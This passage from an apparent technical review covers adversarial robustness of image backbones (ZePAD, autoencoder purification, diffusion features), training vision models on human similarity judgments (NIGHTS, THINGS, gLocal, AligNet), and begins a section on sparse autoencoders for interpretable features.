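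EuroSAT stands out because ΔCLIP scores more than 20 points below either ordinary model, although it had no earlier abilities to lose. Under attack, it does worse than random guessing among the ten land types. EuroSAT's images are only 64 pixels wide, so this is also an exception to the rule that robust backbones do well on small images. The cause may be that telling pasture from crops depends on slight differences in colour and texture, but nobody has tested this.

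With ΔCLIP as its image encoder, LLaVA nearly matched the version with an ordinary CLIP of the same input resolution, scoring 75.9% against 76.6% on VQAv2 and 45.1% against 46.1% on TextVQA. Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA itself on attacked images. Training with attacks of size 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of the same size from 41.1% to 52.4%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 69.4%. When LLaVA used an ordinary CLIP, the same procedure failed because training collapsed. As with the robot's gesture network, robust training on the final task seems to need a backbone that is already fairly robust.

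### Mixing two sets of weights

Few users can afford to pretrain an encoder adversarially, but many can download an ordinary encoder and a robust version fine-tuned from it. *Weight interpolation* combines them into one network with weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθᵣ

where θ₀ are the ordinary weights, θᵣ the robust ones, and α a number between 0 and 1. It requires no further training, and the mixed network costs no more to run than either parent. The user only has to try several values of α and measure the results.

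For ordinary fine-tuning, *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* found that interpolation trades accuracy on the new task against accuracy on everything else. For robust CLIP encoders, Wang and colleagues compared interpolation with PMG-AFT, which had higher clean and robust accuracy. However, they gave AutoAttack results only for CLIP, TeCoA and PMG-AFT, so the robustness of the interpolated network is less certain. A fair test has to compute the attack on the interpolated network itself, since perturbations computed for one of the networks it combines may be less effective against it.

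A linear model shows why mixing an ordinary classifier with a robust one can't be expected to keep the full strengths of both. If the ordinary classifier has a weight of 1 on a faint feature and the robust one has a weight of 0, an even mixture has a weight of 0.5. Because that weight applies to every image, attacked or not, the mixture gets half the ordinary classifier's benefit from the feature on clean images and gives an attacker half the leverage.

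### Keeping two branches

A system with separate branches could avoid this compromise by using ordinary features on clean images and robust features on attacked ones, but it would have to tell the two kinds of image apart. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies here too, because no rule for choosing a branch can help if an attacked image looks exactly like a clean image from another class. Such a system can therefore help only against attacks that leave some recognizable trace.

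Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, built a system of this kind, called ZePAD. Its robust branch contains two public encoders, pretrained by different methods and then fine-tuned on attacked images. Its other branch is an encoder that the user trains on clean images only. Each encoder has its own small classifier, and ZePAD averages the three sets of class probabilities. If m is an encoder's highest class probability, its weight in the average is proportional to

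m · e^{3(m − 0.5)}

so a confident encoder counts for more. If the clean encoder gives its top class 95% and the two robust ones give theirs 70%, the clean encoder gets 59% of the total weight. Lei and colleagues expected it to be more confident on clean images and the robust encoders to be more confident on attacked ones.

They tested how much each part contributed, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 by DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, and ANIMALS10, a downstream dataset of photographs of ten kinds of animals. The figures match those they report elsewhere for robust fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, not on ANIMALS10.

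| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard testing, no defence | 85.01% | 35.46% |
| Both branches, no adversarial fine-tuning | 90.84% | 59.40% |
| Without the two-encoder robust branch | 91.57% | 70.35% |
| Without the clean branch | 84.51% | 72.47% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.66% | 74.71% |

The clean branch adds seven points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness in this test. But most of the improvement over standard testing comes from using more encoders. The combination scores 90.84% even without adversarial fine-tuning, so the full method gains less than one point over a comparable ordinary system.

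The "zero sacrifice" in the title doesn't hold everywhere. In one set of tests with other pairs of encoders, average clean accuracy was 1.9 points below the baseline on CIFAR-10 and slightly below it on two other datasets, but higher on the remaining three. ZePAD also took about 30% longer to run than a single encoder and used more than twice the memory. Before running it, the user has to fine-tune two encoders adversarially and train a third.

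The attacks used to test ZePAD are a bigger concern than its overhead. All of them target public pretrained encoders, and the attacker doesn't know the downstream task. In what Lei and colleagues call the "white-box" version, the attacker knows both public encoders but not the clean encoder, the classifiers or the rule that combines them. These attacks realistically model someone who targets many unknown systems at once, but they don't measure how well ZePAD would resist an attacker who has a copy of it.

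Such an attacker would exploit the weighting rule by targeting the clean encoder. That encoder has had no adversarial training, so the attacker could probably make it almost certain of a wrong class. If its top probability reached 1 while the two robust encoders were each 60% sure of the right class, the formula would give it 73% of the weight, and the wrong class would win easily. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment.

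### Cleaning the image before the backbone

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, leave the backbone unchanged and put a robust autoencoder in front of it. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds the image from that vector. Theirs learns to rebuild images accurately and to give an attacked image nearly the same vector as the clean one. The user trains this small network adversarially and never has to attack the large backbone. This can save substantial time, since they cite an example where adversarial training took more than 20 hours and ordinary training took one.

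They proved that if the vectors are stable enough, an attack can raise the downstream loss by only a limited amount. The limit is proportional to how fast the final prediction can change as the vector changes. In the complete system, the rebuilt image still passes through the undefended backbone, which may react strongly to small differences, so the limit could be too large to be useful. The limit also doesn't cover clean accuracy, and any detail the autoencoder fails to rebuild never reaches the backbone. An adapted attack would have to target the autoencoder and the backbone as one network.

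### Frozen diffusion features

Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise, so their features might be less sensitive to small perturbations even without adversarial training. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, test this with models trained without labels. They add a chosen amount of random noise to an image, pass it once through the frozen diffusion network, and take the activations from a middle layer. They train only a small classifier on these features, either a linear layer or a single attention layer.

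| Dataset and classifier | Noise step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, attention | 150 | 74.3% | 39.0% |
| ImageNet, linear | 90 | 61.9% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10, attention | 10 | 88% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, attention | 30 | 85% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, attention | 90 | 73% | 39% |

A higher noise step means more noise. Raising the step from 10 to 90 lowers the attention classifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points and raises its accuracy under attack by 37. The noise probably hides the attacker's perturbation along with faint details of the image. An ordinary transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 97.9% on clean images, about 25 points above the most robust of these classifiers. In object detection, raising the noise step from 60 to 120 lowered the clean score from 59 to 45 and raised the scores under attack to between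 42 and 44.

Training takes little compute because it updates only the small classifier, but every prediction requires a pass through the diffusion network. Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that both clean and robust accuracy are lower than those of the best adversarially trained networks.

Even the robust accuracies in the table may be too high. Under AutoAttack, the linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 fell to 4 or 5%, although one of them had scored 61% under PGD. The attention classifiers scored higher under AutoAttack than under APGD, which is one of AutoAttack's component attacks. The best of them scored 56% under AutoAttack and 44% under APGD. Such a result should be impossible on the same images, because AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all its attacks fail.

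The random noise is a likely cause. A perturbation that works with one sample of noise may fail when the network draws another, so the attack looks weaker than it is. An adapted attack would average its gradients over many noise samples, but Yagoda and colleagues don't describe doing this. Until someone runs such an attack, the loss in clean accuracy is better established than the gain in robustness.

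## Training models to match human similarity judgments

Adversarial training makes features more human-like only as a side effect. A more direct method is to show people several images, ask which are most alike, and train the backbone to give the same answers. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu et al., 2024) found that this training improved counting, retrieval and often segmentation, but lowered accuracy on most datasets of ordinary photographs. The outcome depends heavily on the kind of similarity people judged.

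### What the human data contains

Three datasets supply most of the judgments in this research.

| Dataset | Question for participants | What differs between the images | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPPS | Which of two distorted patches is closer to the original? | Noise, blur, compression, colour errors | About 484,000 judgments |
| NIGHTS | Which of two variations is closer to a reference image? | Layout, pose, shape, colour, number of objects | About 20,000 triplets |
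| THINGS | Which of three objects is the odd one out? | The kind of object | 4.7 million judgments |

BAPPS, a dataset from 2018, covers low-level similarity. Its patches are only 64 pixels wide, so that people attend to the distortions rather than the content. In a second task, participants say whether a patch and its distorted version look the same. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses BAPPS to test whether models judge distortions as people do.

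NIGHTS covers what researchers call mid-level similarity. For each triplet, an image generator produced a reference and two variations with roughly the same subject, such as a plate of apples with one apple missing or with the plate moved to the side. The dataset includes only triplets for which six to ten people all agreed on which variation was more similar to the reference.

The THINGS judgments come from 12,340 people who compared photographs of 1,854 objects, one per object. The triplets are random, for example an airplane, an elephant and a football, so people mostly rely on broad categories such as "animal" or "vehicle". Many of these choices are debatable, so even a perfect model could match only about 67% of individual answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

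### A loss that compares distances

Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned several vision transformers on 13,900 NIGHTS triplets, using LoRA to limit how much the weights could change. They measured the distance between two images as one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Let d₊ be the distance from the reference to the variation that people chose, and d₋ the distance to the other one. The loss for a triplet is

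max(0, 0.05 − (d₋ − d₊))

Suppose d₊ = 0.32 and d₋ = 0.30 at first. The backbone places the image people chose farther from the reference than the other image, so the loss is the required margin plus the difference in distance, 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Training pulls the chosen image toward the reference and pushes the other away. Once d₊ = 0.27 and d₋ = 0.33, the gap of 0.06 exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects the weights.

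The loss doesn't reward the backbone for keeping distinctions that the triplets don't involve. The backbone could represent two species of bird more similarly without penalty, as long as it still ranked the NIGHTS images correctly by similarity.

A vision transformer computes one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. Segmentation and depth estimation need the patch vectors, so for these tasks Sundaram and colleagues appended the average patch vector to the image vector before computing distances. This let human judgments about whole images train the patch vectors too.

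### Better at counting and retrieval

All the downstream tests used frozen backbones. For segmentation, the researchers trained one linear layer on the patch vectors of DINO and DINOv2. Alignment improved 16 of 20 scores (two backbones, five datasets and two measures). DINO improved on all ten of its scores, with the usual overlap score on ADE20K rising from 0.342 to 0.391. DINOv2 improved on only six, and its overlap score on Pascal VOC fell from 0.686 to 0.635.

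For depth, 27 of 36 scores improved, again more consistently for DINO (17 of 18) than for DINOv2 (10 of 18). The 36 scores include six closely related measures of each depth map, so they provide much less evidence than 36 independent tests would.

Sundaram and colleagues suggested that DINOv2 had less to gain on datasets that had helped to shape its pretraining data, since further training could move it away from them. This explanation fits the segmentation results, where all four declines were on such datasets. It fits the depth results less well, because DINOv2 did worse on five of six measures on one indoor dataset from its pretraining collection but better on all six on another.

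Counting improved the most consistently. When the researchers predicted the number of objects in an image from the labelled images nearest to it, alignment reduced the error in 35 of 36 comparisons. On Clevr-Count, a set of computer-drawn scenes, DINOv2's average error fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84. NIGHTS contains many triplets in which the number of objects changes, so training on people's answers probably made the backbones more sensitive to that number.

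However, when Sundaram and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Clevr-Count, alignment lowered accuracy for five of the six backbones. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.6%. They argue that classification accuracy is a poor measure here because, when there are seven objects, a guess of six counts as just as wrong as a guess of two. Another possible reason is that a nearest-neighbour method depends entirely on distances, which the alignment loss changes directly, while a linear classifier can give a feature a large weight even if it hardly affects distance. Alignment may have made the number of objects affect distances more without making it easier for a linear classifier to extract.

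Retrieval also depends on distances, and it improved for every backbone. In DeepFashion2, the task is to match a customer's photograph of a garment with shop photographs of the same item. With CLIP, the share of searches whose first result was correct rose from 4.6% to 8.6%. With an ensemble that joins the features of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP (a public counterpart of CLIP), it rose from 13.5% to 23.4%.

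Aligned backbones were also better at choosing examples for another model. For each image to classify, Sundaram and colleagues used a backbone to retrieve the three nearest labelled images, then put them in the prompt of OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model. Accuracy improved on four quite different datasets, including house numbers and medical photographs of the retina, and again when they replaced OpenFlamingo with a newer model. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports a gain in working out from brain activity what a person is looking at, a task where likeness to people matters for its own sake.

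### Worse at naming what is in a photograph

To test classification, Sundaram and colleagues trained linear classifiers on VTAB, a collection of 19 datasets. The last column of the table shows the average change over six backbones: DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP, the ensemble, and SynCLR, which learned from generated images.

| Dataset | DINOv2: original | DINOv2: aligned | CLIP: original | CLIP: aligned | Average change |
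|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 81.9% | 77.0% | 80.6% | 78.1% | −4.2 points |
| Pets | 95.9% | 89.7% | 87.6% | 85.5% | −3.7 |
| Textures | 82.8% | 80.2% | 76.6% | 76.0% | −3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 87.7% | 76.5% | 76.4% | −2.8 |
| Flowers | 99.7% | 97.9% | 95.5% | 93.4% | −2.7 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 95.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% | −0.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 96.4% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 95.9% | +0.3 |
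| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.2% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 69.2% | +3.8 |
| sNORB (viewing angle) | 55.3% | 64.7% | 37.5% | 42.6% | +7.6 |
| dSprites (position) | 59.7% | 79.2% | 67.6% | 80.2% | +18.1 |

VTAB counts seven of its datasets as natural images, the first six in the table and SVHN. On the first six, accuracy fell in 34 of 36 comparisons, usually by a few points. The gains were largest on datasets whose labels describe an object's position or orientation. Accuracy on medical and satellite images changed little.

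Sundaram and colleagues' explanation is that images that look alike can belong to different fine-grained classes. For example, two photographs might show dogs of different breeds in the same pose on the same lawn, while a third shows a dog of the first breed asleep on a sofa. Someone judging overall appearance would pair the two lawn photographs, but a breed classifier has to pair the first with the third. The images in a NIGHTS triplet share roughly the same subject, so the judgments give the backbone a lot of training signal about pose and layout and almost none about breed.

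The results in the table are consistent with this. Performance improved on position and viewing angle, fell on pet breeds, and hardly changed on the broad object categories of Caltech-101. But it fell about as much on textures and scenes as on pets, and neither textures nor scenes are an obvious case of classes that differ only in small details. The researchers also suggest, as a more general reason, that judgments about appearance may be the wrong kind of supervision for naming things.

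Fine-tuning on a small set of artificial images, whatever the labels, could have caused some of the loss, but two comparisons suggest it didn't cause all of it. SynCLR, which had already been trained on artificial images, also lost accuracy on all six natural datasets other than SVHN. In tests on part of VTAB, tuning on the same number of BAPPS or ImageNet triplets often preserved the original accuracy better than tuning on NIGHTS, so the content of the judgments matters.

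### Which judgments, and how much training

In the same comparison, the training datasets ranked in the opposite order on the tasks that NIGHTS improves. Sundaram and colleagues took 13,900 triplets each from NIGHTS, BAPPS and THINGS, and built a fourth set from ImageNet in which each triplet had two images from one category and one from another. NIGHTS gave the largest gains in counting, retrieval, segmentation and depth. For counting and retrieval, training on BAPPS or the ImageNet triplets made little difference, and training on THINGS made the backbone worse.

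This shows that not just any additional triplets would have helped. It also suggests that the judgments must concern properties relevant to the new task. A backbone trained on BAPPS learns about compression damage, which matters little when matching a coat to a shop photograph. One trained on THINGS learns that coats are like other clothes, which doesn't help it find the right coat.

More training on NIGHTS isn't always better either. On DeepFashion2, retrieval improved sharply at first but declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed better than the original backbone's. With batches of 16 triplets, 1,000 steps is slightly more than one pass through the data. The researchers normally trained for eight passes and kept the version that best predicted unseen NIGHTS judgments. For a particular task, it's probably better to choose the stopping point by performance on that task, because agreement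 with people may still be rising after task performance has begun to fall.

*Beginning with You* (2025) instead trains a CLIP-style model on NIGHTS, with the same loss, before training it on any captioned images. The backbone therefore has no earlier abilities to lose, and training on captions can then add the distinctions that NIGHTS leaves out.

### Rearranging categories without mixing neighbours

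The poor results with THINGS are surprising, because other researchers had used the same judgments to improve classification. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) observed that ordinary training does little to control how a model arranges groups of images relative to each other. A classifier must be able to separate tabby cats from other classes, but its loss doesn't require tabbies to be closer to other cats than to raccoons. Similarly, once two groups of images are far enough apart, their exact positions barely affect CLIP's loss. The researchers call this large-scale arrangement the *global* structure of a representation, and the arrangement of close neighbours its *local* structure. Because THINGS judgments are about broad categories, they could supply the global structure.

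They left the backbone frozen and learned a linear transform of its output, x′ = Wx + b, where W is a square matrix. For each THINGS triplet, the similarities S between the transformed vectors give a probability that images a and b are the most alike pair:

p(a, b) = e^{S_ab} / (e^{S_ij} + e^{S_ik} + e^{S_jk})

Here i, j and k are the three images, and a and b are two of them. The *naive* transform maximizes the probability of the human choices, with a penalty on large entries of W. This penalty can hurt performance on other tasks. Suppose one feature separates animals from vehicles and another separates two breeds of dog. Predicting the judgments requires the first feature but hardly ever the second, so the penalty shrinks the second toward zero. If it shrinks to a twentieth of its size, a new classifier needs a weight 20 times as large to tell the breeds apart. A classifier trained on five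 examples with a penalty on large weights is unlikely to learn such a weight.

The alternative, called *gLocal*, minimizes

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ ‖W − cI‖²

L_global is the same loss on human choices, and α sets the balance between the first two terms. L_local compares each ImageNet image's similarities to other images before and after the transform, and grows when close neighbours change. The last term pulls W toward a multiple of the identity matrix I, which would leave the arrangement of the images unchanged. Features that don't affect the human judgments therefore keep roughly their old size.

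The table gives results for CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Five-shot accuracy is the average over six datasets, with five labelled examples per class. Anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether an image belongs to a known class, and its score is the probability of ranking an image from outside the class as more anomalous than one from inside it.

| Measure | Original | Naive transform | gLocal |
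|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour | 100% | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Five-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The naive and gLocal transforms matched human similarity judgments equally well, but the naive one lowered five-shot accuracy by 20 points, while gLocal raised it by two. The naive transform hurt few-shot learning in all three tabulated CLIP models, though it improved anomaly detection in two of them. This is roughly what one would expect, because anomaly detection only requires telling members of a class from everything else, which depends less on fine detail than few-shot learning does.

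gLocal's gains were also largest for broad categories. On Entity-13, which groups ImageNet classes into 13 large categories and tests on subclasses absent from the training examples, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On CIFAR-100 and textures, two of the CLIP models got slightly worse, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet showed no consistent benefit. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks don't represent the concepts people use to organize objects, in which case no linear transform can bring them out.

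As a check, they trained the transform on deliberately wrong answers, in which the odd one out was never the one people chose. This either left the representation unchanged or made downstream accuracy substantially worse. The benefit therefore depends on the content of the human judgments, not just on adding a transform.

### From human judgments to millions of artificial ones

The same group later aligned the backbone itself. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes their method, AligNet. *Nature* published a version of the paper in November 2025 (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025).

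AligNet uses THINGS only to prepare a teacher. The researchers took a large image-text model, SigLIP-So400m, and learned a linear transform much like gLocal's, which raised the model's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. They fitted the transform to estimates of how people's answers would be divided rather than to single choices. They grouped the ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's features and drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, the teacher gave a probability to each of the three pairs, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They then trained smaller backbones to reproduce these probabilities, penalizing large changes to the backbones' original weights.

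Levels is a new set of odd-one-out judgments, collected from 473 people to test different levels of similarity. Its coarse triplets show images from three different categories, and its fine triplets show three images from the same category. The table includes a control in which the teacher model had no human alignment.

| Backbone | Coarse: original | Coarse: unaligned teacher | Coarse: AligNet | Fine: original | Fine: unaligned teacher | Fine: AligNet |
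|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (ImageNet labels) | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| DINO | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |

An individual participant matched the majority of the others on 61.9% of the coarse triplets, so the aligned models predict the majority better than a typical participant does. This is possible because an individual's answers include personal quirks that the majority vote averages out. The gains on fine triplets are smaller, and DINO didn't improve on them, but none of the backbones agreed less with people after alignment.

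With a frozen backbone and one labelled example per class, downstream accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of backbone and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on pets rose to 2.7 times its previous level. All the backbones also improved on BREEDS, the collection that includes Entity-13. In BREEDS, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognize poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models misclassify them, the average gain was 5.6 points and the largest 9.5.

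Much of the few-shot gain came from the teacher rather than from human alignment. Backbones that learned from the unaligned teacher improved nearly as much as those that learned from the aligned one. Human alignment still added a small, statistically significant benefit and gave the better result in 80 of 110 combinations. Its contribution may have been larger on BREEDS, since some students outperformed the teacher on one of the four BREEDS datasets.

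The strongest backbones also gained the least. SigLIP got slightly worse on damaged images and on paintings and other renditions. Its successor, SigLIP2, changed negligibly or got worse on ImageNet variants, although its few-shot accuracy still improved in most cases. Practitioners who start from a recent image-text backbone can expect smaller gains than the headline results.

AligNet and adversarial training seem to help with different kinds of unfamiliar image. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared their AligNet ViT-B with published figures for an adversarially trained ViT-B. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on the renditions in ImageNet-R (50.7% vs. 40.2%), while AligNet was more accurate on ImageNet-A (15.2% vs. 8.8%) and on ImageNet itself (77.6% vs. 73.4%). The two networks used different training recipes, so only the large differences are informative.

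### How the same judgments can help and harm

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fine-tuned backbones directly on THINGS. This lowered one-shot accuracy on ImageNet in almost all cases, which agrees with Sundaram and colleagues' results. Whether the data hurts performance therefore depends on how it is used.

The small number of photographs may be one cause. A network that can change many of its weights may fit the 1,854 objects in ways that don't carry over to others. Consistent with this, backbones fine-tuned directly on THINGS agreed with people less on held-out THINGS triplets than AligNet backbones did. But a shortage of data can't be the whole problem, because AligNet kept most of its downstream benefit when the researchers cut either the number of ImageNet photographs or the number of triplets a hundredfold.

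The choice of triplets seems to matter more. Random triplets of ImageNet images gave consistently and substantially worse results than triplets with two related images and one unrelated one, even with the same teacher. Many random triplets have no clear answer. If people split evenly over whether an airplane belongs with an elephant or a football, a network trained with a loss that allows only one answer has to learn an arbitrary choice, whereas the teacher's probabilities can show that the two options are close.

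The methods that succeed also preserve structure that THINGS doesn't cover. gLocal penalizes changes to an image's close neighbours, and AligNet's teacher keeps its own fine distinctions and passes them to the student along with the human-like arrangement of categories. Sundaram and colleagues' triplet loss has no term that does this. LoRA limits the form of their weight changes, but it doesn't require images of Dalmatians to stay close together.

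Finally, Sundaram and colleagues tested THINGS-trained backbones mainly on counting, retrieval and other tasks in which broad categories are of little use, while Muttenthaler and colleagues concentrated on classification with very few labels. With only one labelled photograph of each pet breed, a classifier benefits from a representation that already places related images roughly together. A classifier with a full training set can learn those groupings and needs the fine details, so losing them hurts it more. This may partly explain why DINOv2 improved on pets in one study and lost six points in the other, although the human data and training methods also differed.

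### Is moderate alignment worse than none?

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) proposed that the relationship between alignment and learning from few examples is U-shaped. In their argument, a teacher named Alice describes a new object to a student named Bob by answering questions like "Is it closer to this object or to that one?" Bob interprets each answer using his own representation. If Alice and Bob disagree about a fraction ε of these comparisons, each answer is wrong for Bob with probability ε.

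This is the same as sending bits over a noisy line that flips each one with probability ε. Information theory gives the amount of useful information per answer as

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1/C.

| Agreement (1 − ε) | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
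| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

At 50% agreement, the answers are as useful to Bob as coin flips. At 10%, he can learn as fast as at 90% by reversing every answer. The mathematics is sound, but the lower half of the table is hard to apply to a real backbone. A backbone that agreed with people 10% of the time would have to place most objects further from similar objects than from dissimilar ones, and a linear classifier trained on a few labels has no separate step for detecting this and reversing the answers.

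Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 ImageNet models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with 1 to 80 examples per class and measured accuracy on unusual versions of ImageNet. The table shows the average accuracy of five models at each level of alignment, measured as the correlation between the models' similarities and people's ratings.

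| Test images | Five most aligned | Five nearest the average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (misleading photographs) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The models in the middle did worst on all three, and few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern. Differences between groups of five models can easily reflect their size or training data, so the statistics for all 491 are more informative. After adjusting for ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between a model's squared distance from average alignment and its accuracy on these test sets was between 0.17 and 0.24. For one-shot learning on CIFAR-100, alignment predicted about 20% of the variation. The relationship was weaker for greyscale clothes and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the images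 people had rated.

This supports a U shape among existing models more strongly than it supports the theory. The theory puts the lowest point at 50% agreement, but the test measures distance from the average model, which need not have 50% agreement. Models in the same family also resemble each other. For example, all the BEiT transformers had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so much of the left side of the U may be due to a few successful designs that happen to be unlike people.

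The two transforms of CLIP provide a more direct test because both change the same model. They agree with people on THINGS almost equally often (60.13% and 60.05%), but their five-shot accuracies are 47.6% and 69.9%. The level of agreement can't explain that difference, so how fast a model learns depends at least as much on what it lost in reaching that level.

### Are better classifiers more human-like?

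If human-like representations were simply good representations, better classifiers should agree more with people. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training 722 networks on ImageNet images reduced to 64 pixels and comparing their similarity judgments with people's on BAPPS.

The perceptual score is the average percentage of people who share a network's choice. If four of five people say that the second patch is closer to the original, a network that picks the second patch gets 80% and one that picks the first gets 20%. People score only 73.9 because they often disagree with each other, and a network with random weights already scores 64.3, so differences of one or two points are meaningful.

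The score first rose with ImageNet accuracy and then fell. The highest-scoring networks had accuracies between 20% and 40%. EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3% accuracy, scored 67.2, while ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy, scored 68.5. A six-layer ResNet scored 69.1. One shallow ResNet trained with early stopping scored 70.2, as high as earlier networks trained directly on BAPPS.

The same pattern appeared across changes in depth, width, training time and weight decay, so it isn't specific to one architecture. Its cause is unknown. The networks' sensitivity to distortions didn't correlate with their scores, which counts against the explanation that accurate classifiers ignore distortions that don't change the label. A six-layer network that matches human judgments of blur is more useful for comparing a compressed or restored image with the original than as a general backbone.

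Models' agreement with people about kinds of object doesn't closely follow their accuracy either. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently closer to people's judgments. In the AligNet experiments, the small ImageNet transformer agreed with people on 39.3% of THINGS triplets before alignment, while the two larger ones agreed on about 35%, barely better than guessing.

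*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained small networks from scratch to sort ImageNet images into only 2 to 64 groups. Some groupings came from another network's features and others from raw pixels. These networks matched human similarity judgments on THINGS better than every other network in the comparison, but sorting images into so few groups hardly requires telling two breeds of dog apart.

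The result makes sense because people use broad distinctions to compare THINGS images such as an airplane, an elephant and a football. A network trained only on broad distinctions represents little else that could interfere with them. But the number of classes can't be the only influence on agreement with people. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories with networks trained on 565 everyday categories. On coarse triplets, the smaller set gave better agreement for AlexNet (42.8% versus 38.4%) but slightly worse agreement for ResNet-50 (45.0% versus 46.5%).

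*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* also finds the best agreement with people at an intermediate point, between models trained to generate images and models trained to tell them apart. Claims about agreement still need to specify the level of similarity. AligNet greatly improved agreement about categories but changed scores on BAPPS by less than two points, and Colin and colleagues found that only coarse agreement was associated with more interpretable features.

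General progress may also bring models closer to people without any training on similarity judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two of Google's multimodal models on the Levels triplets. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the majority's choice on 55.0% of the coarse triplets, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 61.3%, almost exactly as often as an individual person. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and two models can't establish a trend, but the direction is the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found for blur and noise.

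## Whether features people can understand cost performance

A backbone's judgments of which images look alike can match people's even if people can't understand any of its individual features. Someone who has to check why a system flagged a medical scan needs to know what those features respond to. Restricting a network to features people understand would probably reduce performance, because a network that can use any pattern should do at least as well.

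Some researchers compare existing models to see whether the more capable ones have less understandable features. Others change how a network learns so that its features become easier to understand, then measure how its performance changes. Only the second method can directly show that making features easier to understand lowers performance. Among existing models, those with the best benchmark scores also tend to be newer and to have learned from more data, often without category labels, and any of these differences could affect how understandable their features are.

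### Unmixing a layer with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers have to decide what counts as a feature before they can ask whether people can understand it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, a single entry in a layer's vector of activations, isn't a natural unit for human understanding. It is the obvious choice, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things.

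The usual explanation was *superposition*. If a network needs more concepts than it has neurons, it can store them as overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts, so it means little by itself. But when only one concept is present, we can identify it from the direction of the whole vector. If all three occur together, they cancel out, so this works only for concepts that rarely occur together.

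A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover such directions. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, sets all but the largest few to zero, and rebuilds x from what is left:

z = TopK(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d to make ‖x − x̂‖² small. Each column of W_d is one direction, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly it is present. For a ViT-B transformer, Colin and colleagues used 7,680 directions, ten times the number of entries in x, and limited the autoencoder to 38 of them per image patch. With so few allowed, using a direction for something that tends to occur as a unit, such as a wheel, helps reduce the error, even though the loss doesn't refer to people.

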